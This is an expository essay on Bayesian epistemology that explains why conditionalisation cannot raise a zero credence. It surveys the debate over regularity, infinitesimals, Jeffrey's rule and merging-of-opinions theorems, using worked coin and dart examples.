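# Zero-probability hypotheses: why conditionalisation cannot revive them, and how an agent can stay open to every possibility

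## Credences, conditionalisation and the problem of zero

In Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree, a zero-probability hypothesis is one to which an agent gives the lowest degree of belief, 0. The agent may still regard the hypothesis as possible. But under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, no evidence that had a positive probability can raise the hypothesis above 0. Philosophers and probability theorists have argued since the 1950s over what to make of this. Some conclude that a rational agent never gives 0 to a real possibility. Others think such zeros are harmless or unavoidable, and look for the fault in the usual definition of conditional probability.

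### Degrees of belief and how they change

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1. To assign credences systematically, one starts with a set of possibilities, Ω, each of which settles every question under consideration. In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, Weisberg takes Ω to be {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} for the roll of a die. A proposition is the set of possibilities in Ω at which it is true, so "the die shows an even number" is {2, 4, 6}. "A and B" is the overlap of the sets A and B, and a contradiction is the empty set, because it is true at no possibility.

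A probability function P gives each proposition a number and obeys three axioms:

- P(A) is at least 0 and at most 1.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Most Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences satisfy at least the basic probability axioms, including the addition rule for two mutually exclusive propositions. Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, which are standard in mathematics, extend this rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive propositions. This extension is called countable additivity, and some philosophers reject it. With or without it, the empty set has probability 0, because adding it to a proposition changes nothing. The axioms also allow propositions other than the empty set to have probability 0.

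Learning needs one more notion, the probability of A given B. The usual definition is the ratio formula:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which has no value when P(B) = 0.

The conditional probability P(A|B) is the share of B's probability that falls on possibilities where A is also true. Conditionalisation is the rule that when an agent learns B and nothing more, its new credence in A is its old P(A|B).

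Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and an agent has credence 0.9 that it is fair and 0.1 that it is two-headed. The probability of heads is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, of which the two-headed hypothesis contributes 0.1. If the coin lands heads, the agent's credence that it is two-headed rises to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. After ten heads in a row, it would be about 0.99. An agent who starts with a lower nonzero credence just needs more heads to reach the same level. Starting at one in a million, the agent's credence passes one half at the twentieth consecutive head. An agent who starts at 0 stays at 0, because the numerator is 0 after every toss.

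Conditionalisation has features that make Bayesians reluctant to give it up. Weisberg points out that it always turns one probability function into another, and that the order in which two pieces of evidence arrive doesn't affect the final credences. Hypotheses gain credence when their predictions come true, and gain most when the prediction was otherwise surprising. But since P(B|B) = 1, learning B also sets the agent's credence in B to 1 and in anything incompatible with B to 0. A zero can therefore come from the agent's starting credences or from learning.

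### Probability zero, impossibility and two different troubles

Suppose a dart is equally likely to land on any point of a board. Each point must then have probability 0, because if each had the same positive real probability, the probabilities of enough points would add up to more than 1. Yet the dart does hit one of the points. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* says that, on the standard theory, events with probability zero "occur all the time".

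Whether a proposition is impossible depends on whether it is the empty set, not on the probability that P assigns to it. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, builds his account on this difference between impossibility and probability zero. He lets Ω contain the agent's doxastic possibilities, the ways things might be that the agent has not ruled out with certainty. The agent can then have credence 0 that the dart will hit the exact centre without being certain that it will miss.

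Assigning a proposition this kind of zero probability causes problems whether it is the hypothesis A or the evidence B in P(A|B).

If a hypothesis A has probability 0 and the agent learns some B with positive probability, the ratio formula is well defined and gives 0, so the agent's credence in A stays at 0. This result looks wrong, because one would expect a sufficiently striking B to make some difference.

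Conditionalisation is undefined when the evidence has probability 0. Weisberg illustrates this with an example of Alan Hájek's, in which someone picks a point at random on the Earth's surface. The probability that the point lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, seems to be 1/2. But the equator is a line on a surface, so its probability is 0 and the ratio formula gives 0/0. An agent who learned that the point was on the equator and tried to conditionalise would have no new credence in anything, including matters unrelated to geography. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argues from such cases that the ratio formula fails as an analysis of conditional probability, because people already had that concept and it applies where the formula has no value.

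Zero-probability hypotheses and zero-probability evidence pose separate problems, and solving one need not solve the other. Replacing the ratio formula with a notion of conditional probability that has a value even when P(B) = 0 gives the right answer in the equator case. But if a hypothesis A has probability 0, evidence B with positive probability still cannot raise that probability. Every serious replacement keeps the multiplication rule P(A|B) × P(B) = P(A and B). Since P(A and B) is 0, P(A|B) must also be 0 when P(B) is positive. Only evidence that itself had probability 0 could raise the probability of A. Whether that is good enough is one of the main points in dispute.

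### Regularity and its defenders

Regularity is the requirement that a rational agent give credence 0 only to what is impossible. It would remove both problems, at least at the start of inquiry, because no possible hypothesis would begin at 0 and no possible evidence would have probability 0.

Both the requirement and the word "regular" appear in Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Carnap worked with formal languages. In a language with finitely many names, he required every complete description of a world to have a positive probability, so that no logical possibility was excluded at the start. For a language with infinitely many names he took limits, and a universal law, which makes a claim about every individual, could then have probability 0, even though a physicist might want to give it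 some credence. Carnap responded by explaining the confirmation of a law as confidence in its next instance, but this left the law itself at probability 0.

A second line of thought came from betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that credences should be coherent, meaning that if they are read as betting rates, no combination of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. Credences that obey the probability axioms meet this condition. Abner Shimony strengthened it in 1955, as Wenmackers recounts in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, by also ruling out bets on which the agent might lose and could at best break even. An agent with credence 0 in something possible fails the stronger condition, because that agent would consider it fair to promise a dollar if the thing happens and charge nothing for the promise. Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) showed that obeying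 the ordinary axioms is necessary and sufficient for de Finetti's weaker condition, and that Shimony's needs one more axiom, which Kemeny called "highly controversial".

Later writers call the Shimony–Kemeny condition "strict coherence", a phrase that neither Shimony nor Kemeny seems to have used at first. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) records that Shimony said "coherence" and Kemeny "strict fairness", and that many people had since adopted "strict coherence". Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, credits the phrase to a 1971 text by Carnap, which must be too late, since it was already in use by 1968. Some authors use "strict coherence" for regularity alone. It is more useful to apply it to the probability axioms and regularity together, since regularity by itself already has a name.

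The defenders also disagree about what "impossible" means, often without saying so. Tang classifies them by the kind of possibility they meant. Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap meant logical possibility. Robert Stalnaker, who endorsed a version of the requirement in 1970, meant epistemic possibility, or compatibility with what the agent knows. David Lewis meant truth at some possible world. Hájek, who rejects the requirement, states it in terms of doxastic possibility. These readings make very different demands. For example, it is not a logical truth that a given person exists, so on the logical reading it would be irrational for anyone to be fully certain of their own existence.

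Most of the recent literature goes back to two texts of 1980. Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* is mainly about how credences should follow objective chances. It discusses regularity in only two paragraphs, about what he called the initial credence function, the credences a reasonable agent would have before any experience. Brian Skyrms dealt with regularity in a brief appendix to a book. Both held that an agent who starts with a credence of 0 could never correct it by learning, and both handled the case of the dart with infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Shimony had seen in the 1950s that infinite sets of possibilities would require something similar, and Carnap had begun a theory of such credences that was also not published until 1980. According to Easwaran, philosophers in the area generally accepted Lewis and Skyrms's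 answer for several decades.

Lewis's requirement applies only to the starting point. Weisberg calls this Initial Regularity and contrasts it with Continuing Regularity, which also forbids the agent from later assigning zero to anything but a contradiction. Continuing Regularity conflicts with conditionalisation because, as Hájek observes, an agent who conditionalises on E ends up with P(E) = 1, although E is hardly ever a logical truth. The conflict disappears on the doxastic reading, provided that learning E really makes the agent certain of it. The possibilities where E is false then drop out of Ω, and the agent assigns zero only to things it has ruled out. But this doesn't help an agent who was wrong about E.

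The best-known critics of regularity are Hájek, Timothy Williamson and Easwaran. In 2007 Williamson used an infinite series of coin tosses to argue that infinitesimals do not rescue regularity. Easwaran replied to the 1980 arguments one by one and proposed that we can use conditional credences and the set Ω to draw the distinctions for which Lewis and Skyrms wanted infinitesimals. Bottazzi and Katz still defend infinitesimals in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes* (2025). They answer several recent criticisms and maintain that a physical set-up such as a fair spinner does not by itself determine which number system we should use to describe it.

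### Three tests for a proposal

The dispute over regularity stems from a practical problem, which is how to choose credences and an updating rule that never permanently rule out a possibility. One can change the credences, the definition of conditional probability, or the updating rule, but it is easy to fix one of these and overlook a gap in another. Three questions help in judging any proposal.

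1. Can every possibility that deserves protection gain high credence on some evidence or other?
2. Does every proposition that the agent could learn lead to a defined update?
3. Can the agent withdraw a certainty that was mistaken?

The question about high credence comes from Easwaran's reconstruction of the complaint that zeros make an agent stubborn. He remarks that the argument works equally well whether the threshold for "high" is 0.99999 or 0.00001. The question deliberately doesn't require the possibility to start with a positive credence, because regularity is one proposal for keeping possibilities open, and a test that required positive credences would beg the question in its favour.

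An update on B is defined only if the agent's new credences together form a probability function. Otherwise, the agent can't coherently update on the next piece of evidence. Lewis wanted conditionalisation to be defined for every proposition except the empty one. He kept the ratio formula, which divides by the prior credence in the proposition learned, so he had to require a positive credence in every such proposition. Someone who gives up the ratio formula can have the same aim and still allow some of these propositions to have zero credence.

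Starting with regular credences does not ensure that an agent can later withdraw a mistaken certainty. Suppose again that the agent has credence 1/6 in each face of a die, so that every non-empty proposition has positive probability. The agent glances at the die in poor light, takes the result to be even, and conditionalises on that. The faces 1, 3 and 5 drop to 0. If a second look shows a five, the agent has to condition on something that now has probability 0, and the ratio formula is undefined. Weaker evidence, such as a friend's report that the die shows a five, does not help either. As long as the report had positive probability, conditionalising on it leaves the five at 0. Easwaran separates such cases from the dispute over regularity and suggests that giving up a previous certainty calls for an alternative to conditionalisation.

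## Why a hypothesis at zero stays at zero

Conditionalising on evidence of positive probability never raises a credence of 0. This follows from the probability axioms and the ratio formula alone. Let A be the hypothesis, with P(A) = 0, and let B be the evidence, with P(B) > 0.

1. If A is true, then it is true either together with B or without B, and these exclude each other. By the addition rule, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B).
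2. P(A and not-B) is at least 0, so P(A and B) is at most P(A).
3. P(A) is 0 and no probability is negative, so P(A and B) = 0.
4. Therefore P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 0 / P(B) = 0.

The probability of A after conditionalising on B is still 0 however well A predicted B, even if A made B certain and every rival hypothesis made B wildly improbable.

Dividing both sides of line 2 by P(B) also shows that P(A|B) is at most P(A)/P(B), so learning B can multiply an agent's credence in any hypothesis A by at most 1/P(B). To raise its credence from one in a million to one half, the agent has to learn something it gave a probability of at most two in a million. If its credence in A is 0, it can reach a positive credence only by learning something it gave probability 0. This includes evidence that proves A, because if B entails A, then P(B) is at most P(A), which is 0.

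More evidence doesn't help either. After learning B, the agent has a new probability function, P₁, with P₁(A) = 0. If it then learns C, and P₁(C) is positive, the same four lines apply to P₁, so the credence in A stays at 0. In an unending series of such updates, the credence in A is 0 at every stage, so its limit is also 0.

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, states the same fact in terms of certainty. If P(A) = 0, then P(not-A) = 1, and conditionalising by the ratio formula cannot lower a credence of 1. The proof also applies to hypotheses that reach zero through learning.

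### A coin with three hypotheses

Suppose an agent considers three hypotheses about a coin: it is fair, it lands heads 80% of the time, or it always lands heads. The agent gives them credences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The coin then lands heads 20 times in a row. To find its new credences, the agent multiplies each old credence by the probability of 20 heads under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all three.

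| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 20 heads | Product | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.9 | 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095 | 0.00000086 | 0.0007 |
| 80% heads | 0.1 | 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01153 | 0.00115292 | 0.9993 |
| Always heads | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the credence has moved to the 80% hypothesis, and the hypothesis that predicted the run perfectly has gained nothing.

If we now move a credence of one millionth from the fair hypothesis to "always heads", the priors are 0.899999, 0.1 and 0.000001. After 20 heads the products are about 0.00000086, 0.00115292 and 0.000001, which add up to 0.00115478. The new credence in "always heads" is 0.000001/0.00115478, or about 0.0009, which is still small because the 80% hypothesis began with 100,000 times as much. But every further head multiplies the odds of "always heads" against the 80% hypothesis by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and "always heads" overtakes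 it at the 52nd head. After 60 heads the product for the 80% hypothesis is 0.1 × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 0.000000153 and the product for the fair coin is negligible. The credence in "always heads" is then 0.000001/0.000001153, or about 0.87.

After the same 60 heads, the agent who began at 0 is almost certain of the 80% hypothesis, even though under that hypothesis such a run has a probability of only about 1.5 in a million. This agent gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.8, while the agent who began at one in a million gives it 0.97. If the heads continue, the first agent's probability will stay at 0.8 and the other agent's will approach 1.

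### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalisation assumes that the agent becomes certain of the evidence. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, argues that much ordinary learning does not work this way, and borrows an example from Diaconis and Zabell. A listener about to hear a recording of Shakespeare is sure that the reader is either Olivier or Gielgud, and gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, the listener is 0.9 confident that it is Gielgud, but could not state any proposition about the sound that would produce this change by conditionalisation.

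Jeffrey conditionalisation is a rule for such cases. Experience changes the agent's credences in some mutually exclusive alternatives E₁, E₂ and so on, which together had prior probability 1. Writing P for the old credences and P′ for the new ones, the agent sets

P′(A) = P(A|E₁) × P′(E₁) + P(A|E₂) × P′(E₂) + …

The rule is correct when the experience does not change the probability of anything else given each alternative. For instance, hearing the voice changes the listener's opinion on whether the reader loved Vivien Leigh only by changing their opinion on who the reader is. If one alternative ends up with credence 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalisation.

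Jeffrey requires each alternative to have had positive prior probability. So if P(A) = 0, the four-line proof gives P(A|E₁) = 0, P(A|E₂) = 0 and so on, and every term in the sum is 0. Suppose the reader was really Ralph Richardson, to whom the listener had given credence 0. After the recording, the credence in Richardson is 0 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0, however unlike Olivier and Gielgud the voice sounded. Adding Richardson to the list of alternatives, so that the voice could raise the credence in him directly, would not work either, because the formula would then need probabilities conditional on the reader's being Richardson, and the ratio formula leaves these undefined.

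Jeffrey's rule lets an agent learn without creating new zeros, because it does not force the agent to become certain of its evidence. But it cannot raise a probability that is already zero. Easwaran similarly argues in a note that switching to Jeffrey's rule makes no relevant difference to the arguments for regularity, because the rule relies on the same conditional probabilities as ordinary conditionalisation.

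### The gap in the proof

Line 4 divides by P(B), so the proof fails when P(B) = 0, which is its only gap. The multiplication rule then becomes P(A|B) × 0 = 0, which is true for any value of P(A|B). Easwaran points out that the accounts of conditional probability designed for this case allow P(A|B) to have any value from 0 to 1, even if P(A) was 0.

In the dart example, let B be the proposition that the dart hits either the exact centre or one other particular point. Both B and the proposition that the dart hits the centre have probability 0. Yet it seems natural to give the centre a probability of 1/2 given B, and an agent who did so and then learned B would raise its credence in the centre from 0 to 1/2. Rescorla also relies on learning a proposition of probability 0 to explain how an agent could lose a certainty.

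The gap does not help the agent with the coin, because it will never see anything to which it gave probability 0. Every finite run of heads has a positive probability on both the fair and the 80% hypothesis. An infinite run of heads has probability 0 on both, but nobody can observe all of it.

### Merging of opinions

Bayesians often answer worries about the choice of starting credences by saying that shared evidence will eventually bring people's credences close together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem behind this answer in 1962. Whether the theorem applies depends on which events each person gives probability 0.

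Let P and Q be the countably additive credence functions of two agents who conditionalise on the same unending sequence of observations. Together, the observations settle every question the agents have credences about. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if P assigns 0 to every event to which Q assigns 0. P may also assign 0 to other events. By the theorem, if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then with P-probability 1 the agents' opinions merge. That is, the largest difference between their credences over all events, including events that concern the whole infinite future, shrinks towards 0 as the observations accumulate.

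Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, paraphrase absolute continuity as agreement on what events are possible. "Possible" here must mean "of positive probability", and one agent will expect their opinions to merge as long as the other gives positive probability to every event that the first does.

In the coin example, absolute continuity holds in only one direction. Let Q be the agent who gives "always heads" probability 0, and P the one who gives it one in a million. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, because Q divides its credence between two hypotheses to which P also gives positive probability. Q therefore gives probability 1 to their opinions merging. P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q, because P gives an unending run of heads probability one in a million and Q gives it 0. So P, unlike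 Q, is not certain that the disagreement will disappear.

*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, proves a result about whether P should expect its credences to merge with Q's. The result assumes that Q gives positive probability to every piece of evidence to which P does. P can then be split into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, with weight δ, and a remainder concentrated on an event to which Q gives probability 0. P's probability that the two will merge is δ. Its probability that they will polarise, with the largest difference between their credences tending to 1, is 1 − δ, so any outcome in between has probability 0. For the coin, δ is 0.999999, and the remaining one in a million is P's credence in "always heads". If that hypothesis is true, P's credence in it tends to 1 while Q's remains 0. After 60 tosses, the two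 credences are 0.87 apart.

A disagreement over zeros can also spread to a proposition on which both agents were undecided. Nielsen and Stewart describe two agents, one who gives a proposition G credence 0 and one who gives it credence 1. Both think a certain coin toss is fair and independent of G. Both therefore give credence 1/2 to the proposition that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. Once they see heads, the first agent gives this proposition 0 and the second gives it 1, and no later evidence of positive probability will change either credence.

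Giving positive probability to everything one could observe is not enough to keep every hypothesis open, as an example in Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* shows. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin has a 1/2 chance of heads on each independent toss, and another is certain that the chance is 1/3. Both give positive probability to every finite sequence of heads and tails, so neither can observe anything they gave probability 0. But by the law of large numbers, the first agent gives probability 1 to the proportion of heads settling at 1/2, and the second gives this probability 0. They will still disagree completely about this after any number of tosses. An agent who divided its credence between the two hypotheses, say 1/4 and 3/4, would avoid the problem, because both agents' probability functions are absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture.

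Agents who share all their zeros will expect to agree with each other, but they may agree on something false. Suppose two agents both give "always heads" 0. One has credence 0.9 that the coin is fair and 0.1 in the 80% hypothesis, and the other has the reverse. Each agent's credences are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. If the coin always lands heads, then after 20 tosses both are more than 99.9% confident in the 80% hypothesis, and further heads bring them closer together. The theorem does not rule this out, since it concerns what happens with P-probability 1, and an unending run of heads has probability 0 for both. The guarantee is more useful if P is the true chance distribution of the process rather than another person's credences, a reading that Zaffora Blando also discusses. An agent who gives 0 only to events whose chance is 0 will then, with a chance of 1, end up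 with credences that match the chances.

A permanent zero need not harm short-term predictions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, distinguish Blackwell and Dubins's notion of merging from weak merging, which concerns only the next observation. Suppose an agent spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1. It gives probability 0 to the coin being exactly fair, and always will. After k heads in n tosses, its credence in heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin is fair, this approaches 1/2 with probability 1, so the agent eventually predicts each toss about as well as someone who knew the coin was fair. It goes wrong only about events that no finite number of tosses could settle, such as whether the proportion of heads will converge to exactly 1/2.

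Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. The condition has little to do with how close two people's opinions are. Credences of 0.99 and 0.01 in the same event are compatible with it, while 0.000001 and 0 are not. It is also unclear whose credences a person's own should be absolutely continuous with. John Earman suggested that shared decisions about zeros might help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that scientists in one community would then satisfy the condition by definition, which could not show that real researchers satisfy it. Zaffora Blando offers a more substantial reason why some agents might. If two agents have computable credences and agree on which infinite sequences are algorithmically random (roughly, those that pass every computable test for being typical), then on most standard definitions of randomness their opinions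 will merge. Merging in Blackwell and Dubins's sense still requires absolute continuity, however, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994.

Lewis required initial credences to be regular, which means that they give probability 0 only to the empty set. If Q were regular, every P would therefore be absolutely continuous with respect to it. Nielsen and Stewart object that regular measures are impossible on large enough probability spaces, which is true if probabilities must be real numbers.

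## Whether every possibility needs a positive probability

If Lewis was right about regularity, the agent who gave "always heads" a credence of 0 made a mistake before the first toss, and the agent who gives 0 to the dart's hitting the exact centre of the board makes one too. This is easier to accept about the coin than about the dart. Whether the two cases should get the same verdict depends on which possibilities regularity should cover and how good the arguments for it are.

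### Which possibilities to protect

Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap wanted every logical possibility to have a positive probability. In the narrow sense, a proposition is logically possible if the laws of classical logic do not rule it out. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek gives the example "Clinton is the number 17". No law of logic rules this out, but nobody who understands it needs to give it any credence. The probability axioms are not laws of logic either, so an agent who followed the rule would have to give some credence to their being false. A broader sense of "logically possible" avoids these examples by also excluding anything that one can rule out a priori, that is, by reasoning alone.

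Lewis wanted initial credences to give 0 only to the proposition "true at no worlds". His worlds are metaphysical possibilities, or ways things could have been, and an agent cannot always work out in advance what these are. On a common view, water is H₂O in every possible world, because anything with a different composition would not be water. Lewis's rule would then let an agent give credence 1 to "water is H₂O" before doing any chemistry. Tang finds that too lenient, since people had to discover what water is.

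In other cases Lewis's rule seems too strict. Hájek notes that it is metaphysically possible for no thinking thing to exist, so a regular agent must give this some positive credence. Such an agent should be willing to pay a small sum for a bet that pays out only if there are no thinkers, but it will lose that sum in every world where it exists to make the bet. Hájek concludes that a thinker may rationally give credence 0 to there being no thinkers, and suspects that any other credence is irrational. Tang adds the case of someone who is having an experience of blackness and is certain of it, although things could have been otherwise. He also mentions an omniscient being, who would presumably be certain of every truth and would not be irrational for it.

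Conditionalising on any contingent fact also gives probability 0 to its negation, which is still metaphysically possible. This is why Lewis imposes regularity only on initial credences. The restriction deals with Tang's example of blackness, because the person has learned about the experience by having it. Hájek's example is aimed at initial credences, so the restriction does not deal with it so easily. Lewis could reply that nobody ever has the initial credences, and that every thinker learns from its first experience that a thinker exists. But regularity would then be a rule about how evidence should bear on belief, and would no longer specify what credences any actual agent should have.

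The doxastic reading of regularity doesn't conflict with conditionalisation, because the possibilities an agent rules out by learning drop out of Ω. Easwaran therefore thinks critics can't dismiss this version by appealing to conditionalisation alone. Hájek considers it the most promising version, though he thinks it fails too.

Tang worries that the doxastic reading is empty. If a doxastic possibility is anything to which the agent gives a credence above 0, nobody could violate the rule. Easwaran avoids this by treating Ω and the credences as two separate facts about the agent, but his version puts no limit on what the agent may leave out of Ω. An agent who became certain for no reason that no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE (Tang's example) would drop every contrary possibility from Ω and still satisfy doxastic regularity. To criticise that agent, we need a further principle about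 what a rational agent may be certain of. Easwaran calls such principles "transmodal connections", because they link two kinds of possibility. One of them is that whatever is metaphysically possible must also be doxastically possible for a rational agent. Together with doxastic regularity, this principle brings back the metaphysical version and its problems.

Tang proposes a different rule, on which you may give credence 1 to a proposition only if it is a priori impossible for you to give it credence 1 while it is false. If nobody can have credences without existing, the rule lets me be certain that I exist. It also lets an omniscient being be certain of everything, because such a being couldn't be wrong. But it forbids the rest of us to give credence 1 to the claim about the asteroid, or to water's being H₂O. The dart is still a problem, because the rule also forbids giving credence 1 to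 its missing a particular point. Tang suggests that if Bayesians found a way to represent certainty separately from credence 1, the rule could apply to certainty alone. Easwaran's Ω is one way to represent it separately.

With this amendment, Tang's rule is a good answer to the question of what an agent may drop from Ω, but it is demanding. An agent could conditionalise only on evidence about which it could not be mistaken, and would have to use Jeffrey's rule for everything else. The agent with the die, for example, should not have become certain after a glimpse in poor light.

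The doxastic version of regularity says that an agent must give positive probability to every possibility that stays in Ω. Hájek notes that an agent can violate this in two ways, by giving a live possibility 0 or by giving it no credence at all. Non-measurable sets, for example, are sets of points on a line that have no defined length, so a probability function that matches probability to length gives them no value. Some philosophers also hold that a person who is deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to their own options. If either kind of gap is rationally permissible, doxastic regularity is false even if zeros are never acceptable. But most of the debate is about zeros, and defenders of regularity have three main arguments against them.

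### The argument from learning

Lewis's first reason for regularity was that he wanted it to make sense to conditionalise on any proposition except the empty one. Easwaran reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. An agent can learn any proposition that is doxastically possible for it.
2. When a rational agent learns B, it replaces P(A) with P(A|B), for every proposition A.
3. P(A|B) is by definition P(A and B)/P(B), so it has no value when P(B) = 0.
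4. Learning something cannot leave a rational agent without any credences.
5. Therefore a rational agent never gives credence 0 to a doxastically possible proposition.

Easwaran accepts premise 4 and has no serious objection to premise 1. In a passage that Easwaran quotes, Skyrms allowed that premise 2 might have exceptions and that some changes of belief might need "external rules". Easwaran replies that these would be unusual cases, such as giving up an earlier certainty, and that the argument could still hold for ordinary learning.

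He objects to premise 3. The ratio formula is only one account of conditional probability. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each took conditional probability as basic and gave axioms for it directly. Kolmogorov stipulated the ratio formula in the first chapter of his 1933 book but offered another account in the fifth. All three alternatives allow P(A|B) to have a value when P(B) is 0, as the equator example requires.

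This reply gives up the ratio formula, under which an agent's unconditional credences fix all its conditional ones. The agent then needs conditional credences that its unconditional credences do not determine. Easwaran thinks this is an acceptable drawback, and cites Hájek's 2003 paper for the view that conditional credence is at least as fundamental as unconditional credence. A defender of regularity might answer with Vann McGee's claim that Popper's approach and the use of infinitesimals "come to the same thing", because one can translate between them. Easwaran points out that many different assignments of infinitesimals translate into the same Popper function, so an agent can have all the conditional credences it needs without having any particular infinitesimal credences.

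One can also doubt premise 1. Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, points out that only certain propositions could be evidence for beings like us. We could have as evidence that a multimeter appears to read 3.1 volts, but not that the theory of relativity is true, because nobody simply observes that. So even if we keep the ratio formula, the argument would require positive credence only in possible evidence. Pruss adds that human brains can distinguish only finitely many perceptual states. An agent with finitely many possible observations could assign each an ordinary positive real number as its probability, and would never need to conditionalise on anything with probability 0.

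Easwaran does draw one requirement from the argument: an agent should have some coherent way of updating on any information that is possible for it. This is the second of the three tests for a proposal, and an agent can pass it whether or not it gives some possibilities zero probability.

### The argument from stubbornness

Lewis's other reason concerned the hypothesis rather than the evidence. Someone who began with an irregular credence function and conditionalised would, he wrote, "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Skyrms similarly asked how something that starts at zero could "come to have a posterior probability different from zero". In Easwaran's version, the argument runs:

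1. If P(A) = 0, then P(A and B) = 0.
2. When an agent learns B, it replaces P(A) with P(A|B), for every proposition A.
3. P(A|B) is by definition P(A and B)/P(B), so it is 0 or has no value when P(A and B) = 0.
4. Therefore an agent with credence 0 in A will never have high credence in A, whatever it learns.
5. For any reasonable agent and any doxastically possible A, there is some evidence that would give the agent high credence in A.
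6. Therefore a reasonable agent never gives credence 0 to a doxastically possible proposition.

Again Easwaran rejects the ratio formula in premise 3, since without it evidence of probability 0 can raise a credence of 0.

A defender could reply that nobody ever learns such things. The usual examples of possible propositions with probability 0 involve infinite precision, and no human can observe where a dart landed to infinitely many decimal places. Easwaran answers that the argument has a false premise whether or not a proposition of probability 0 can be evidence. If it can, premise 3 is false, since learning that proposition can lift another one from 0. If it can't, he thinks premise 5 is false, since it doesn't seem stubborn to withhold high credence from a proposition one could never learn, whatever else one learns.

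The dilemma works well for the dart. Suppose the best available instrument locates the dart to within a micrometre. No reading could single out the exact centre, because infinitely many other points would fit the reading equally well, so an agent who keeps the centre's probability at 0 isn't ignoring any evidence.

This argument works less well for hypotheses that people test indirectly. Pruss points out, though not in reply to Easwaran, that nobody can learn the theory of relativity as a piece of evidence, yet observations ought to be able to confirm it. The same is true of "always heads", understood as the hypothesis that the coin has a chance of 1 of landing heads on every toss. No observation amounts to learning that hypothesis, but 60 heads in a row strongly favour it over its rivals. An agent who still gives it probability 0 after such a run does seem stubborn, even though every observation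 had positive probability. So the fact that one can't learn such a hypothesis directly does not show that one may reasonably refuse to believe it.

Easwaran could fairly say that his second alternative concerned cases of infinite precision. He also has an argument directly against Lewis and Skyrms, who gave infinitesimal credences to propositions whose credence must lie below every positive real number. Easwaran calls such propositions minuscule, whether their credence is infinitesimal or 0. If P(A) is infinitesimal and P(B) is an ordinary positive number, P(A and B) is at most P(A), so P(A|B) is at most an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number, which is still infinitesimal. An agent with infinitesimal credences can therefore raise a minuscule proposition to a high credence only by learning another proposition that was minuscule. Anyone who objects to this when the credence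 is 0 should also object when it is infinitesimal.

Starting with an infinitesimal credence instead of 0 helps little in the coin example. Suppose the agent's credence in "always heads" starts at an infinitesimal ε, with 0.1 for the 80% hypothesis and practically all the rest for the fair coin. After 60 heads, its credence in "always heads" is about ε/0.000000153, or 6.5 million times ε. That is still infinitesimal, and so smaller than one in a trillion, and it will remain so after any finite run. The agent still gives heads on the next toss a probability of almost exactly 0.8, so in practice it is as stubborn as the agent who started at 0, even though its credences are regular.

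The complaint about stubbornness therefore supports giving a positive real credence to every hypothesis that observation ought to be able to confirm. This requirement differs from regularity. It is stricter for the coin, because an infinitesimal credence isn't enough. For the dart it is weaker, since no realistic evidence could confirm that the dart hit an exact point, so a credence of 0 does no harm.

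Pruss argues that even a positive real number may not be enough. We expect scientists to be able to confirm a theory such as relativity within a human lifetime, or at least before the universe runs down. They can make only finitely many observations in that time, so a prior that is too low could not rise far enough. He suggests that 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would be too low for relativity, given the probabilities we tend to assign to observations. The threshold depends on how quickly evidence can accumulate. In the coin example, "always heads" with a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would overtake the 80% hypothesis at the 1,022nd head, which would take less than an hour at one toss every three seconds. But Pruss's general point holds, because if an agent can encounter only finitely many bodies of evidence, one of them has the lowest positive probability. Since evidence B can multiply a credence by at most 1/P(B), a hypothesis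 whose prior is less than half that probability can never reach a credence of one half.

A rule that required testable hypotheses to start above some such threshold would not be a formal rule like the probability axioms, because someone would have to decide which hypotheses deserve a starting probability that high. Pruss thinks this puts subjective Bayesians, who want as few constraints on starting credences as possible, on "thin ice" if they insist on regularity. He also would not apply the rule to every possibility. For example, it is possible that there have been 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ fair coin tosses in the universe, all of them heads, but he sees no reason to expect that anyone could confirm this in time.

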